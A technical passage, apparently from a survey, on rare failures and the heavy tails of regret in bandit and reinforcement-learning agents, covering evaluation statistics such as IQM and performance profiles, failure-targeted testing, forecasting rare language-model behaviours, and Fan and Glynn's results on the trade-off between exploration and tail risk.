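| 2 | 21% | 137 |
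| 3 or more | 63% | 200 |

The estimate can be too low but never too high, and over many tests it averages about 164. If failed runs also differed in regret, the average of three would be even less reliable.

Theoretical results show a similar difference between quantiles and CVaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) proves limits on the estimation error of both. The limit for quantiles holds for any tail, but the one for CVaR requires that the tail not be heavy, meaning that extreme values must become rare quickly enough. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) handles heavy tails with an estimator that truncates extreme samples. In a bandit test, regret can't exceed the horizon times the largest gap, so its tail is bounded at any fixed horizon. But that maximum rises with the horizon, while the number of runs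 in the worst 5% stays the same.

### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues wrote their advice for deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error. Training takes so much computation that most papers report between three and ten runs. To test the effect of using so few, the team ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. The median score across games varied so much between samples that a dependable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs.

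They recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It pools the runs from all tasks, drops the best quarter and the worst quarter, and averages the rest. They calculate its confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs of each task separately. On the Atari games, these intervals were reliable with as few as ten runs per game, but too narrow with three. Detecting a given improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM than with the median.

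However, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops all of Agent B's failures. It scores B at exactly 10 and A at 20, so B looks twice as good. In a test of 20 runs, B's IQM differs from 10 only if at least six runs fail, which happens about once in 3,000 tests. B's mean jumps between 10, 19.5 and 29 from test to test. The IQM is steadier because it estimates only the performance of the middle half of runs. B could fail in 25% of runs and still score 10, but at 30% its score would rise to 29.

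Agarwal and colleagues had a good reason to trim, since one game with an enormous score can dominate the mean on Atari. They also offer the optimality gap, a measure that keeps the bad runs. It is the average shortfall from a target score, with no credit for exceeding the target. If the target is a regret of 20, A's gap is 0 and B's is 9, because 5% of B's runs miss the target by 180.

Their third recommendation, the performance profile, keeps the whole distribution by plotting the share of runs above each possible score. For regret, this gives the tail probability at every level. A's curve stays at 100% up to a regret of 20 and then drops to zero. B's drops to 5% at a regret of 10 and stays there until 200. The curves cross, so neither agent is better at every level.

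The profile has to use individual runs. If the tester first averages B's runs on each instance, B appears to have a regret of 19.5 on every instance. A profile also can't show a failure that never occurred in the test, and a bootstrap band around the profile has no width where that failure would appear.

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) points out that the shaded band around an IQM curve shows only uncertainty about the IQM, and shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate. Readers may mistake it for the spread between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood ran two algorithms 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of the runs of the PPO algorithm failed, and even the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean did not include them.

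Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range of scores. This would reveal a failure rate of 30%, but Agent B's failure rate is right at the 5% cut-off. Its percentile range would be 0% if the failure rate were exactly 5%, and 95% if it were 6%. They also consider tolerance intervals, which widen when there are few runs, but decide that a measure of spread doesn't need the extra complexity. The widening is useful for rare failures, because a percentile range from ten runs looks as precise as one from a thousand.

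### Testing where failure is likely

When failures are very rare, finding one by random testing can take more episodes than training did. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, instead used a learned predictor to choose test conditions in which failure was likely. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that had to stay standing from a random starting pose, and failed if it fell. The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need over 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

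The finished agents failed too rarely for a predictor to learn from them, so the team trained a neural network on records from earlier in the same agents' training, when failures were more common. The network estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To search for a failure, the team drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed.

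| Goal | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates aimed to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The savings are smaller for estimates because they have to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

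A test made up of hard conditions would exaggerate the failure rate, so the team corrected the estimate with importance sampling. They drew conditions at random and accepted each for testing with probability √f, where f is its predicted failure probability. They then gave each failure a smaller weight if its condition was more likely to enter the test:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{Z}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{C_t}{\sqrt{f(X_t)}}$$

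Here X_t is the condition in test t, C_t is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over ordinary conditions. If f is accurate, using its square root minimizes the estimate's variance.

Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, and the agent crashes on 10% of those and never on the others, for an overall failure rate of 0.1%. A random test of 1,000 tracks has a 37% chance of including no crashes. Now suppose the predictor ranks the tracks correctly but gets the risks wrong, giving hard tracks a risk of 0.25 and easy tracks 0.0001. Hard tracks then make up about 34% of the test, which will include about 34 crashes. Each crash is given a weight of 0.03 to correct for the extra hard tracks, so the estimated failure rate is still about 0.1%.

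The method is less reliable when the predictor misses a type of failure. Suppose the agent also crashes on 0.1% of the easy tracks, which doubles the overall rate to about 0.2%. Just over half of the tests would include no easy-track crashes and give an estimate near 0.1%. In the others, each easy-track crash would count 50 times as much as a hard-track crash. The estimate is still right on average, but the estimate from a single test will usually be too low or too high.

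Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in different ways from its earlier versions. To guard against this, they suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the random result if it includes several failures. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often found failures with little testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent.

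The method also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions were still tied with no failures. With the predictor, the researchers could pick a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice from those 36. The last version was not the most reliable, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

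In a simulated bandit, a tester can choose the early rewards as well as the instance. Suppose all of B's failures happen in runs where the better arm gives no reward on its first three picks. That opening has a probability of 0.4 cubed, or 6.4%, so B must fail in about 78% of those runs. A tester could force the opening in 100 runs and multiply the observed failure rate by 0.064 to estimate the overall rate. The standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 ordinary runs. But the estimate would miss any failures that followed a different opening.

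### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Even a well-chosen test may contain far fewer cases than an agent will face in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, build on this earlier work and try to predict failures that don't appear in the test. For each query in a test set, they measure how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. A model that refuses a query in one test may still have a small chance of answering it.

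The team transforms the ten highest probabilities using extreme value theory and fits a line to them. They assume that if p is the failure probability of the riskiest query in n, −log p shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. For example, if p is 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest in 1,000, −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Another factor of 0.75 gives 4.5, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is 10 to the power −4.5, or about 1 in 32,000.

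When the method used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a curve fitted to all the queries did so 72% of the time. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten queries happen to be riskiest. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would not be true if an attacker adapted to the model.

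Extrapolation needs a quantity that rises gradually towards failure. A tester could estimate B's failure rate on each of many bandit instances and use those rates to forecast the highest rate in a larger set. The regrets of B's successful runs are all 10, so a tester couldn't use them to predict that another run could reach 200.

### AI agents that succeed once but not every time

Language-model agents that use computers can also succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. In 2024, Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this by the chance that several runs of the same task all succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to an agent based on GPT-5 that attempted each desktop task in the OSWorld benchmark ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded all ten times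 on only about 36%.

The share of tasks with ten successes also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 95% of attempts. If the first has a 5% chance of failing each attempt on any task, it succeeds in all ten attempts on 60% of tasks. If the second always fails on one task in twenty and never on the others, it succeeds in all ten on 95% of tasks.

The team then looked for the causes, using three runs per task and McNemar's test to compare each task's two results. Removing randomness from the model's choice of words raised the number of consistently solved tasks by about 20 for two open models, but lowered it by 20 for a third. Clearer instructions helped more. With them, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in all three runs on 58% of tasks, up from 45%, so some of the failures that looked like chance came from ambiguous tasks.

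*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. It scores consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers changes in wording, technical faults and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over 24 months.

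Five runs per task make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on a task has a true consistency score of 0 but an expected measured score of 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and are often lopsided. Averaging over more tasks doesn't remove this error. An agent that fails 5% of the time gets a perfect consistency score on 77% of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average. They examine violations most closely on a customer-service benchmark with 26 tasks. With five runs per task, or 130 in total, a violation that has a 1% chance of occurring in each run has a 27% chance of never appearing.

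## Why algorithms with the best average regret have heavy tails, and what lighter tails cost

Some of the language models above abandoned the best arm in most of their runs. Good bandit algorithms do so far less often, but they still fail occasionally, because an algorithm that keeps average regret as low as possible explores just enough to make failures rare. Fan and Glynn worked out how often such an algorithm has very high regret and how much extra exploration makes those runs rarer.

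### The least exploration that works

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the average regret of a consistent algorithm has a lower limit. An algorithm is consistent if, on every instance in some class, the expected number of times it picks each worse arm grows more slowly than any positive power of T. An agent that always picks the first arm is not consistent, though it has no regret when that arm is best. The greedy agent and Agent B are not consistent either, because they fail at a constant rate, so they pick worse arms in proportion to T on average.

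The limit uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence d(p, q), which measures how easily we can tell an arm with mean p from an arm with mean q by looking at rewards from the first. For rewards of 0 or 1, it is

$$d(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

For normally distributed (Gaussian) rewards with variance σ², the divergence d(p, q) is (p − q)² / (2σ²). If an arm's true mean is q, the chance of a misleading sample, in which n of its rewards look like rewards from an arm with mean p, is roughly exp(−n · d(p, q)).

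Lai and Robbins showed that, for large T, a consistent algorithm must pick each worse arm i at least about this many times on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] \approx \frac{\log T}{d(\mu_i,\mu^{*})}$$

On the instance with means 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.081. The limit is about 85 picks of the worse arm in 1,000 rounds, or a regret of 17. Agent A's 100 picks and regret of 20 are close to this limit.

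Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if it attains the limit on every instance in its class. Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB, are both optimized for suitable families of reward distributions. KL-UCB gives each arm an index equal to the largest plausible mean q, where q is plausible if n · d(average, q) is at most log t. Here n is the number of times the agent has picked the arm and t is the current round.

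### How a run of bad luck becomes a failure

Fan and Glynn's main theorem concerns the chance that an optimized algorithm's regret exceeds x. For many kinds of continuous reward, including Gaussian ones, this tail probability is

$$P(R(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for any x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale: log P divided by log x approaches −1 as T grows, so the true probability may differ from 1/x by a constant or a slowly changing factor. The researchers describe this as the tail of a Cauchy distribution, cut off at the largest regret possible in T rounds.

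The tail can't be much heavier. By Markov's inequality, the chance that regret exceeds x is at most the average regret divided by x. Average regret grows as log T, so the probability of regret proportional to T is at most about log T / T. Fan and Glynn showed that optimized algorithms come close to this maximum.

The proof for two arms compares the real instance with an imaginary one. Let the best arm have mean μ₁ and the other μ₂. In the imaginary instance, the first arm's mean is some lower value m, below μ₂, so the second arm is best. An optimized algorithm would then pick the first arm only about log T / d(m, μ₂) times and spend nearly all the other rounds on the second. It will do the same in the real instance if the best arm's rewards happen to look like rewards from an arm with mean m for that many picks. The probability of this is about

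$$\exp\left(-\frac{\log T}{d(m,\mu_2)}\,d(m,\mu_1)\right) = T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}.$$

Any m below μ₂ gives a possible route to failure, and the most likely route has the smallest exponent. The table shows four routes for Gaussian rewards with variance 1, a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000. The probabilities are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| How far the best arm seems to fall below the other | Picks for which it must look this bad | Exponent | Rough probability |
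|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 460 | 4.00 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 18 | 1.44 | 2 in a million |
| 2 | 5 | 1.21 | 14 in a million |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 39 in a million |

A few very low rewards at the start are much more likely than hundreds of slightly low ones. As m falls further, the exponent approaches 1, so the failure probability is about 1/T.

Lucky rewards from the worse arm are very unlikely to cause a lasting failure, because the agent keeps picking that arm and the new rewards correct its estimate. For the worse arm to look as good as the best one over 5,000 picks, its average would have to be 0.2 too high, which has a probability of about exp(−100). Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with high regret, the worse arm's average is almost always close to its true mean, so the error is in the estimate of the best arm, which the agent has stopped picking.

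The same argument explains why the algorithm can't reduce regret by exploring less. If it picked a bad-looking arm half as often, the exponent would also halve, so when two arms are nearly equal, failures would occur with probability about 1 over the square root of T. Each failure adds regret proportional to T, so average regret would grow as the square root of T, and the algorithm would no longer be consistent. Fan and Glynn use this reasoning to give a new proof of the Lai-Robbins limit.

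### Rewards of 0 and 1

The tail is somewhat lighter when rewards are 0 or 1, because an arm's rewards can't be worse than all zeros. The exponent approaches its minimum, log(1 − μ₁) / log(1 − μ₂), as m approaches 0. For means of 0.6 and 0.5, this is log 0.4 / log 0.5, or about 1.32. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail for KL-UCB has exactly this exponent.

This number follows from the index. Suppose the best arm gives no reward on its first n picks. The largest plausible mean is then 1 − t^(−1/n), which rises with t and reaches 0.5 at about round 2ⁿ. An agent that gets ten zeros therefore does not pick the arm again until about round 1,000, or about round 8,000 after thirteen zeros. Each extra zero doubles the wait and has a probability of 0.4, so the chance of waiting at least x rounds is about x to the power log 0.4 / log 2, or −1.32.

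The greedy agent never returns to an arm after such a start, while KL-UCB eventually does because its index for a neglected arm keeps rising. But KL-UCB may return so late that the run still counts as a suffix failure. For means of 0.6 and 0.4, the exponent is 1.79, so a failure lasting most of 10,000 rounds has a probability of about 1 in 15 million. For means of 0.6 and 0.59, the exponent falls to 1.03, almost the same as for Gaussian rewards.

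With more than two arms, the exponent for KL-UCB still depends only on the best two, because settling on the third-best arm requires both of the better arms to look bad, which is much less likely. But every worse arm adds to average regret.

These results apply in the limit of very long runs, but they seem to be a good guide at ordinary lengths. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with a worse arm at 0.4 and a best arm at 0.475, 0.5 or 0.525, over horizons between 3,400 and 10,000. The measured tail exponents approached the predicted values of 1.26, 1.36 and 1.46.

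### Why the average misses these failures

For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000, the Lai-Robbins limit gives an average regret of about 92. A complete failure has a regret of about 2,000. If such failures occur with probability 1/T, they add only about 0.2 to the average regret, however long the test runs.

The table shows how much failures add to average regret if their probability falls more slowly, or not at all.

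| | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret at the Lai-Robbins limit | 69 | 92 | 115 |
| Added by failures in 1/T of runs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Added by failures in 1/√T of runs | 6 | 20 | 63 |
| Added by failures in 5% of runs | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) gives an example of an exploration rule that fails in a constant fraction of runs. The rule calculates each arm's index using only reward values that the arm has already given. Suppose one arm always gives 1, and the other gives 20 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 2. In 90% of runs, the better arm gives 0 on its first pick, so its index is 0 and the agent never picks it again. Average regret is therefore at least 0.9 × (T − 1), however much exploration the designer builds into the formula.

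Failures with probability 1/T are much harder to find. At T = 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Rare failures do show up in the average of squared regret. At T = 1 million, the typical regret in the Gaussian example is 138, and its square is about 19,000. A complete failure has a regret of 200,000, and its square is 40 billion, so even at a probability of one in a million it adds 40,000 to the average. Fan and Glynn prove that when the tail is 1/x, the average of regret to the power p grows at least roughly as fast as T to the power p − 1, for any p above 1. The average of squared regret therefore grows about as fast as T, although typical regret grows only as log T.

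Many users could accept one failure in 10,000 runs. The main reason to worry about the 1/x tail is that if it gets even slightly heavier, failures start to dominate the average too.

### Noisier or more persistent rewards than expected

How long an optimized algorithm explores depends on how noisy it assumes the rewards are. If they are noisier than that, misleading streaks are more common, but the algorithm still stops choosing a bad-looking arm after the same number of picks. For KL-UCB designed for Gaussian rewards with variance σ², Fan and Glynn prove that the tail exponent is σ² divided by the actual variance. The same holds for Thompson sampling.

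Suppose the algorithm assumes a variance of 1 and T is 10,000. If the actual variance is 1.5, the failure probability rises from about 0.01% to 0.2%. At a variance of 2 it is 1%, and at 4 it is 10%. These are again order-of-magnitude estimates. With a variance of 2, the failure probability is about 1/√T, the middle case in the table above, and average regret grows roughly as √T. Fan and Glynn ran simulations with actual variances from 1 to 4, and the measured exponents approached the predicted ones.

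Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider arms whose rewards have the right mean and variance but carry over a share β of the previous reward's deviation from the mean. Bad rewards then come in clusters, so the algorithm treats a few bad picks in a row as stronger evidence against the arm than they are. The exponent is at most (1 − β) / (1 + β), which is a third when β = 0.5. An exponent of a third gives a failure probability of around 5% at T = 10,000. In the simulations, the exponents were close to this limit.

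Even modest persistence can be enough when rewards are 0 or 1. Fan and Glynn calculated the exponents for a best arm with a long-run mean of 0.8, when the second-best arm's mean is 0.7:

| Chance of a reward after no reward | Chance of a reward after a reward | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 0.70 | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.58 |

The rewards in the first row are independent. In the last two rows the exponent is below 1, so average regret grows as a power of T. The calculation assumes that an arm's reward sequence advances only when the agent picks that arm. If it also advanced at other times, a bad spell could end while the agent was picking another arm.

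Some mistaken assumptions are harmless, but assuming too little noise or too little persistence is dangerous. The version of KL-UCB designed for rewards of 0 or 1 keeps an exponent of at least 1 for any independent rewards between 0 and 1, because rewards of 0 or 1 produce misleading averages at least as easily as any other distribution in that range with the same mean.

### Buying a lighter tail with more exploration

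Fan and Glynn lighten the tail by multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b, for some b > 0. KL-UCB then treats a mean q as plausible if n · d(average, q) is at most (1 + b) log t. The best arm has to look bad for 1 + b times as many picks before the agent stops picking it, so the tail exponent rises to at least 1 + b.

The algorithm also picks each worse arm 1 + b times as often on average. The table shows the effect for Gaussian rewards with an assumed variance of 1, a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000. The last column gives the largest actual variance at which average regret is still guaranteed to grow only as log T.

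| b | Average regret | Rough chance of complete failure | Largest safe variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 115 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 1 in a million | 1.5 |
| 1 | 184 | 1 in 100 million | 2 |

Doubling the average regret makes failures about 10,000 times rarer. In the limit of large T, no algorithm can get the same protection with less average regret. Fan and Glynn prove that if an algorithm's chance of complete failure falls at least as fast as T to the power −(1 + b) on every instance in its class, it must pick each worse arm at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai-Robbins lower bound requires.

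The right b for persistent rewards depends on how persistent they are. In one set of simulations, Fan and Glynn chose b to target an exponent of about 1.1 at several values of β. At β = 0.45, this takes 2.9 times the usual exploration. The measured exponents were close to the target, but Fan and Glynn have no proof that the method works for this kind of reward.

Many practical versions of UCB already explore more or less than the optimized amount. The textbook bonus described earlier, √(2 log T / n), is twice as wide as the optimized one for Gaussian rewards with variance 1/4, the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1. The textbook version therefore explores four times as much and has a tail exponent of at least 4. The extra exploration helps explain why its regret is so high in short tests.

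The smaller bonus that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, the square root of 1/n, has no logarithm, so it never rises while an arm goes unpicked. If the arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4 and the better arm gives no reward on its first seven picks, its index is 0.38. The worse arm's index usually stays above that, so the agent will probably never return to the better arm. The probability of seven unrewarded picks in a row is 0.16%, so the failure rate can't fall much below this however long the run is. The smaller bonus works well over 100 rounds because exploring loses a lot of reward in a run that short, while a failure loses little.

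### Knowing the horizon in advance

Researchers suspected a trade-off between exploration and tail risk before Fan and Glynn proved it. In 2009, Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed that UCB's regret is usually close to its average, but that the probability of regret proportional to T falls only as a power of T. Their upper bounds on the tail depend on how much the algorithm explores. Fan and Glynn point out that establishing a trade-off also requires lower bounds, because the true tail could be much lighter than an upper bound.

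The 2009 paper also gave an algorithm that uses the horizon and keeps regret to the order of log T with probability at least 1 − 1/T. UCB1, a popular version of UCB, is an "anytime" algorithm, meaning that it doesn't use the horizon, and it has no such guarantee. *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies* (Salomon and Audibert, 2011) proved that no anytime algorithm can have this guarantee in general, and that no algorithm of any kind can improve on it. Anytime algorithms can match it if the designer knows enough about the possible reward distributions, and Salomon and Audibert designed some for such cases.

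Knowing the horizon helps an agent recover from an early streak of zeros. With means of 0.6 and 0.5, an anytime agent that sees ten zeros from the best arm near the start ignores that arm until about round 1,000. An agent that knows T = 10,000 can use log T instead of log t from the beginning. After ten zeros, its index for the arm is still 0.60, so it soon tries the arm again. After about fourteen zeros, it would abandon the arm for most of the run. Knowing the horizon therefore prevents many medium-sized failures but not the largest ones.

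*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* calls the weakness of anytime algorithms surprising. (The survey makes the point about high-probability guarantees. In average regret, anytime algorithms can attain the Lai-Robbins limit.)

### Tails that shrink exponentially

More exploration can make the tail lighter than any power of T. Suppose an agent picks a bad-looking arm f(T) times before abandoning it. The chance that the best arm looks bad for that long is roughly exp(−c · f(T)), where c is a constant that depends on the instance. If f(T) is a multiple of log T, this probability falls as a power of T. If f(T) grows as the square root of T, the probability falls much faster, but the agent also picks an arm that really is bad that many times.

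Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, designed an algorithm of this kind for users who care about the worst instance. Its expected regret is at most of order √(T log T) on any instance. The chance of regret proportional to T is at most exp(−c√T), and they prove that no algorithm with near-optimal worst-instance regret can improve on this bound except in the constant c. More generally, for any x, the chance of regret above x is at most exp(−cx/√(KT)), where K is the number of arms. A version that doesn't use the horizon has equivalent guarantees.

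The constants matter at ordinary horizons. When T is 10,000, √T is 100. If c is 1, the chance of linear regret is about 1 in 10⁴³, but if c is 0.1, it is about 1 in 22,000, which is not much better than 1/T.

Gupta and colleagues show that the extra regret is unavoidable. Take two Gaussian instances that differ only in the first arm, which is the better arm in one and the worse arm in the other. The probability that an algorithm fails when the first arm is better is at least exp(−CN), where C is a constant and N is the expected number of times the algorithm picks that arm in the other instance. To get a failure probability as small as exp(−c√T), the algorithm must therefore pick the first arm around √T times when it is worse, which is far more than log T when T is large.

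*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible tail for any regret level and any rate of growth in expected regret. An algorithm that knows the horizon can have a lighter tail on a fixed instance, but knowing the horizon doesn't improve the best possible rate when algorithms are judged by their worst instance.

### Forced exploration and the mean-median gap

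All these methods require some knowledge of how large or noisy rewards can be. Gupta and colleagues designed EL-F to work without it. The algorithm forces the agent to pick any arm it has tried fewer than g(t) times. Once every arm has had that many picks, the agent chooses the arm with the highest index, which is either the arm's plain average reward or a slightly optimistic average. The optimistic average puts more weight on the higher rewards already seen, within a set limit.

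If g(t) grows faster than log t, average regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant. The guarantee covers rewards whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. The chance of regret beyond the cost of the forced picks falls faster than any power of that extra regret. For two Gaussian arms and a slowly growing g, the researchers calculate the rate exactly:

$$P(R(T) > cT) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\text{gap}^2}{2\sigma^2}\,g(T)\right)$$

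In the most likely failure, the best arm looks worse than it is by the whole gap for about g(T) picks. No algorithm with the same limit on average regret can improve the exponent.

When the gap is small, a tail that falls faster than any power of 1/T is safer than KL-UCB's 1/T tail only at enormous horizons. For example, suppose g(t) = (log t)², the gap is 0.2 and the variance is 1. At T = 10,000, the forced-exploration rule guarantees each arm about 85 picks, and the chance that 85 rewards average 0.2 too low is about 3%. KL-UCB's failure probability is roughly 0.01%, because it uses around 460 picks to tell such similar arms apart. The forced-exploration rule would need more than about 10²⁰ rounds to become safer. With a gap of 2, it is already far safer at T = 10,000.

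Gupta and colleagues' simulations show the same weakness. Each algorithm ran 1,024 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. One instance had five arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and the best two arms had mean rewards of 0.60 and 0.53. In the table, "low" exploration guarantees about 5 picks of each arm and "high" about 17.

| Algorithm | Median regret | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| EL-F, low exploration, plain average | 3.3 | 60.0 |
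| EL-F, low exploration, optimistic index | 4.2 | 15.3 |
| EL-F, high exploration, plain average | 11.3 | 19.3 |
| EL-F, high exploration, optimistic index | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| RDS, an earlier method based on resampling | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The median regret of 3.3 in the first row is exactly the regret from the forced picks, so in at least half the runs the agent made almost no other mistakes. The remaining runs raised the mean to 60. Settling on the second-best arm for the whole run gives a regret of 667, so about 8% of runs doing this would explain the gap between mean and median. This version ranks first by median regret and last by mean regret.

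The researchers also multiplied all the rewards by 50. This should only multiply regret by 50, and for EL-F it did. R-UCB behaved differently because it adds a bonus of fixed size to each arm's average, and that bonus was now tiny compared with the rewards. The agent therefore acted almost greedily, which worked well in most runs and very badly in the others. With R-UCB's low-exploration setting, the mean and median regret were both about 89 on the original instance. With the larger rewards, the median was 47 and the mean was 6,554.

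### Other reward distributions, and agents that affect their surroundings

Fan and Glynn's exact results are for families in which the mean determines the whole distribution, such as rewards of 0 or 1. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much wider classes, including all distributions on a fixed interval and heavy-tailed distributions with a known limit on how often extreme values occur. For these classes they study a generalized version of KL-UCB that attains the Lai-Robbins limit.

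Panda and Agrawal prove that the chance of picking the second-best arm more than x times falls at least about as fast as 1/x. Markov's inequality already gives this when x is close to T, but their result also covers much smaller x, only slightly larger than log T. It also shows that failures involving the third-best arm are rarer still. If rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, they find the exact exponent. For the class of all distributions on an interval, and for the heavy-tailed class, the upper and lower bounds don't match, so the true tail may be lighter than 1/x, but nobody has shown by how much.

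In most reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state the agent faces next. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that play N fixed-length episodes and learn how their actions change the state. Like UCB, these agents add a bonus to actions they have rarely tried. Khodadadian and Moharrami use ordinary regret rather than a risk measure, and examine how the tail of regret depends on the bonus.

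In standard algorithms, the square of the bonus grows as log N. Khodadadian and Moharrami replace log N with N^α, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. Their upper bound on the probability of high regret falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution up to a threshold, and more slowly beyond it. A larger α raises the threshold, but it also raises their bound on average regret, which grows as N^α.

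Knowing the number of episodes helps here too. With α = 0.5, the threshold grows as N to the power 0.75 if the algorithm uses the number of episodes, and N to the power 0.67 if it doesn't. Unlike Fan and Glynn, Khodadadian and Moharrami prove only upper limits. They show that larger bonuses guarantee a lighter tail, but not that an agent must accept higher average regret to get one.

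## Scoring arms by variance and by their worst outcomes

The algorithms in the previous section all look for the arm with the highest mean reward, but some users would prefer a different one. In a clinical trial, the treatment that works best on average may have severe side effects in some patients, and a doctor may prefer one that works slightly less well but more consistently. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) uses this example to introduce a bandit problem in which the best arm has the best trade-off between mean and variance.

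### The mean-variance score

If an arm has mean μ and variance σ², its score is

$$\mathrm{MV} = \sigma^2 - \rho\,\mu.$$

Lower scores are better. The user chooses ρ, the risk tolerance. At ρ = 0 only variance counts, and as ρ grows the ranking approaches a ranking by mean.

Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and arm 2 has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Arm 1's mean is higher by 0.2 and its variance is higher by 0.96, so the preferred arm switches at ρ = 0.96 / 0.2 = 4.8.

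| ρ | Score of arm 1 | Score of arm 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | Arm 2 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.76 | Arm 2 |
| 4.8 | −3.80 | −3.80 | Tie |
| 10 | −9.00 | −7.96 | Arm 1 |

Sani and colleagues score an agent in the same way, using the variance and average of the rewards it received during a run. Its regret is the difference between this score and the score it would have had if it had picked the best arm in every round. This regret is measured per round, so for a good agent it should fall towards zero as the run gets longer.

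### Why exploration adds variance

An agent that switches between arms with different means gets more variable rewards than either arm would give alone. If it picks the worse of two arms in a share p of rounds, its regret per round is approximately

$$p\,\Delta + p(1-p)\,\Gamma^2,$$

where Δ is the difference between the arms' scores and Γ is the difference between their means. The first term resembles ordinary regret. Sani and colleagues call the second the exploration risk.

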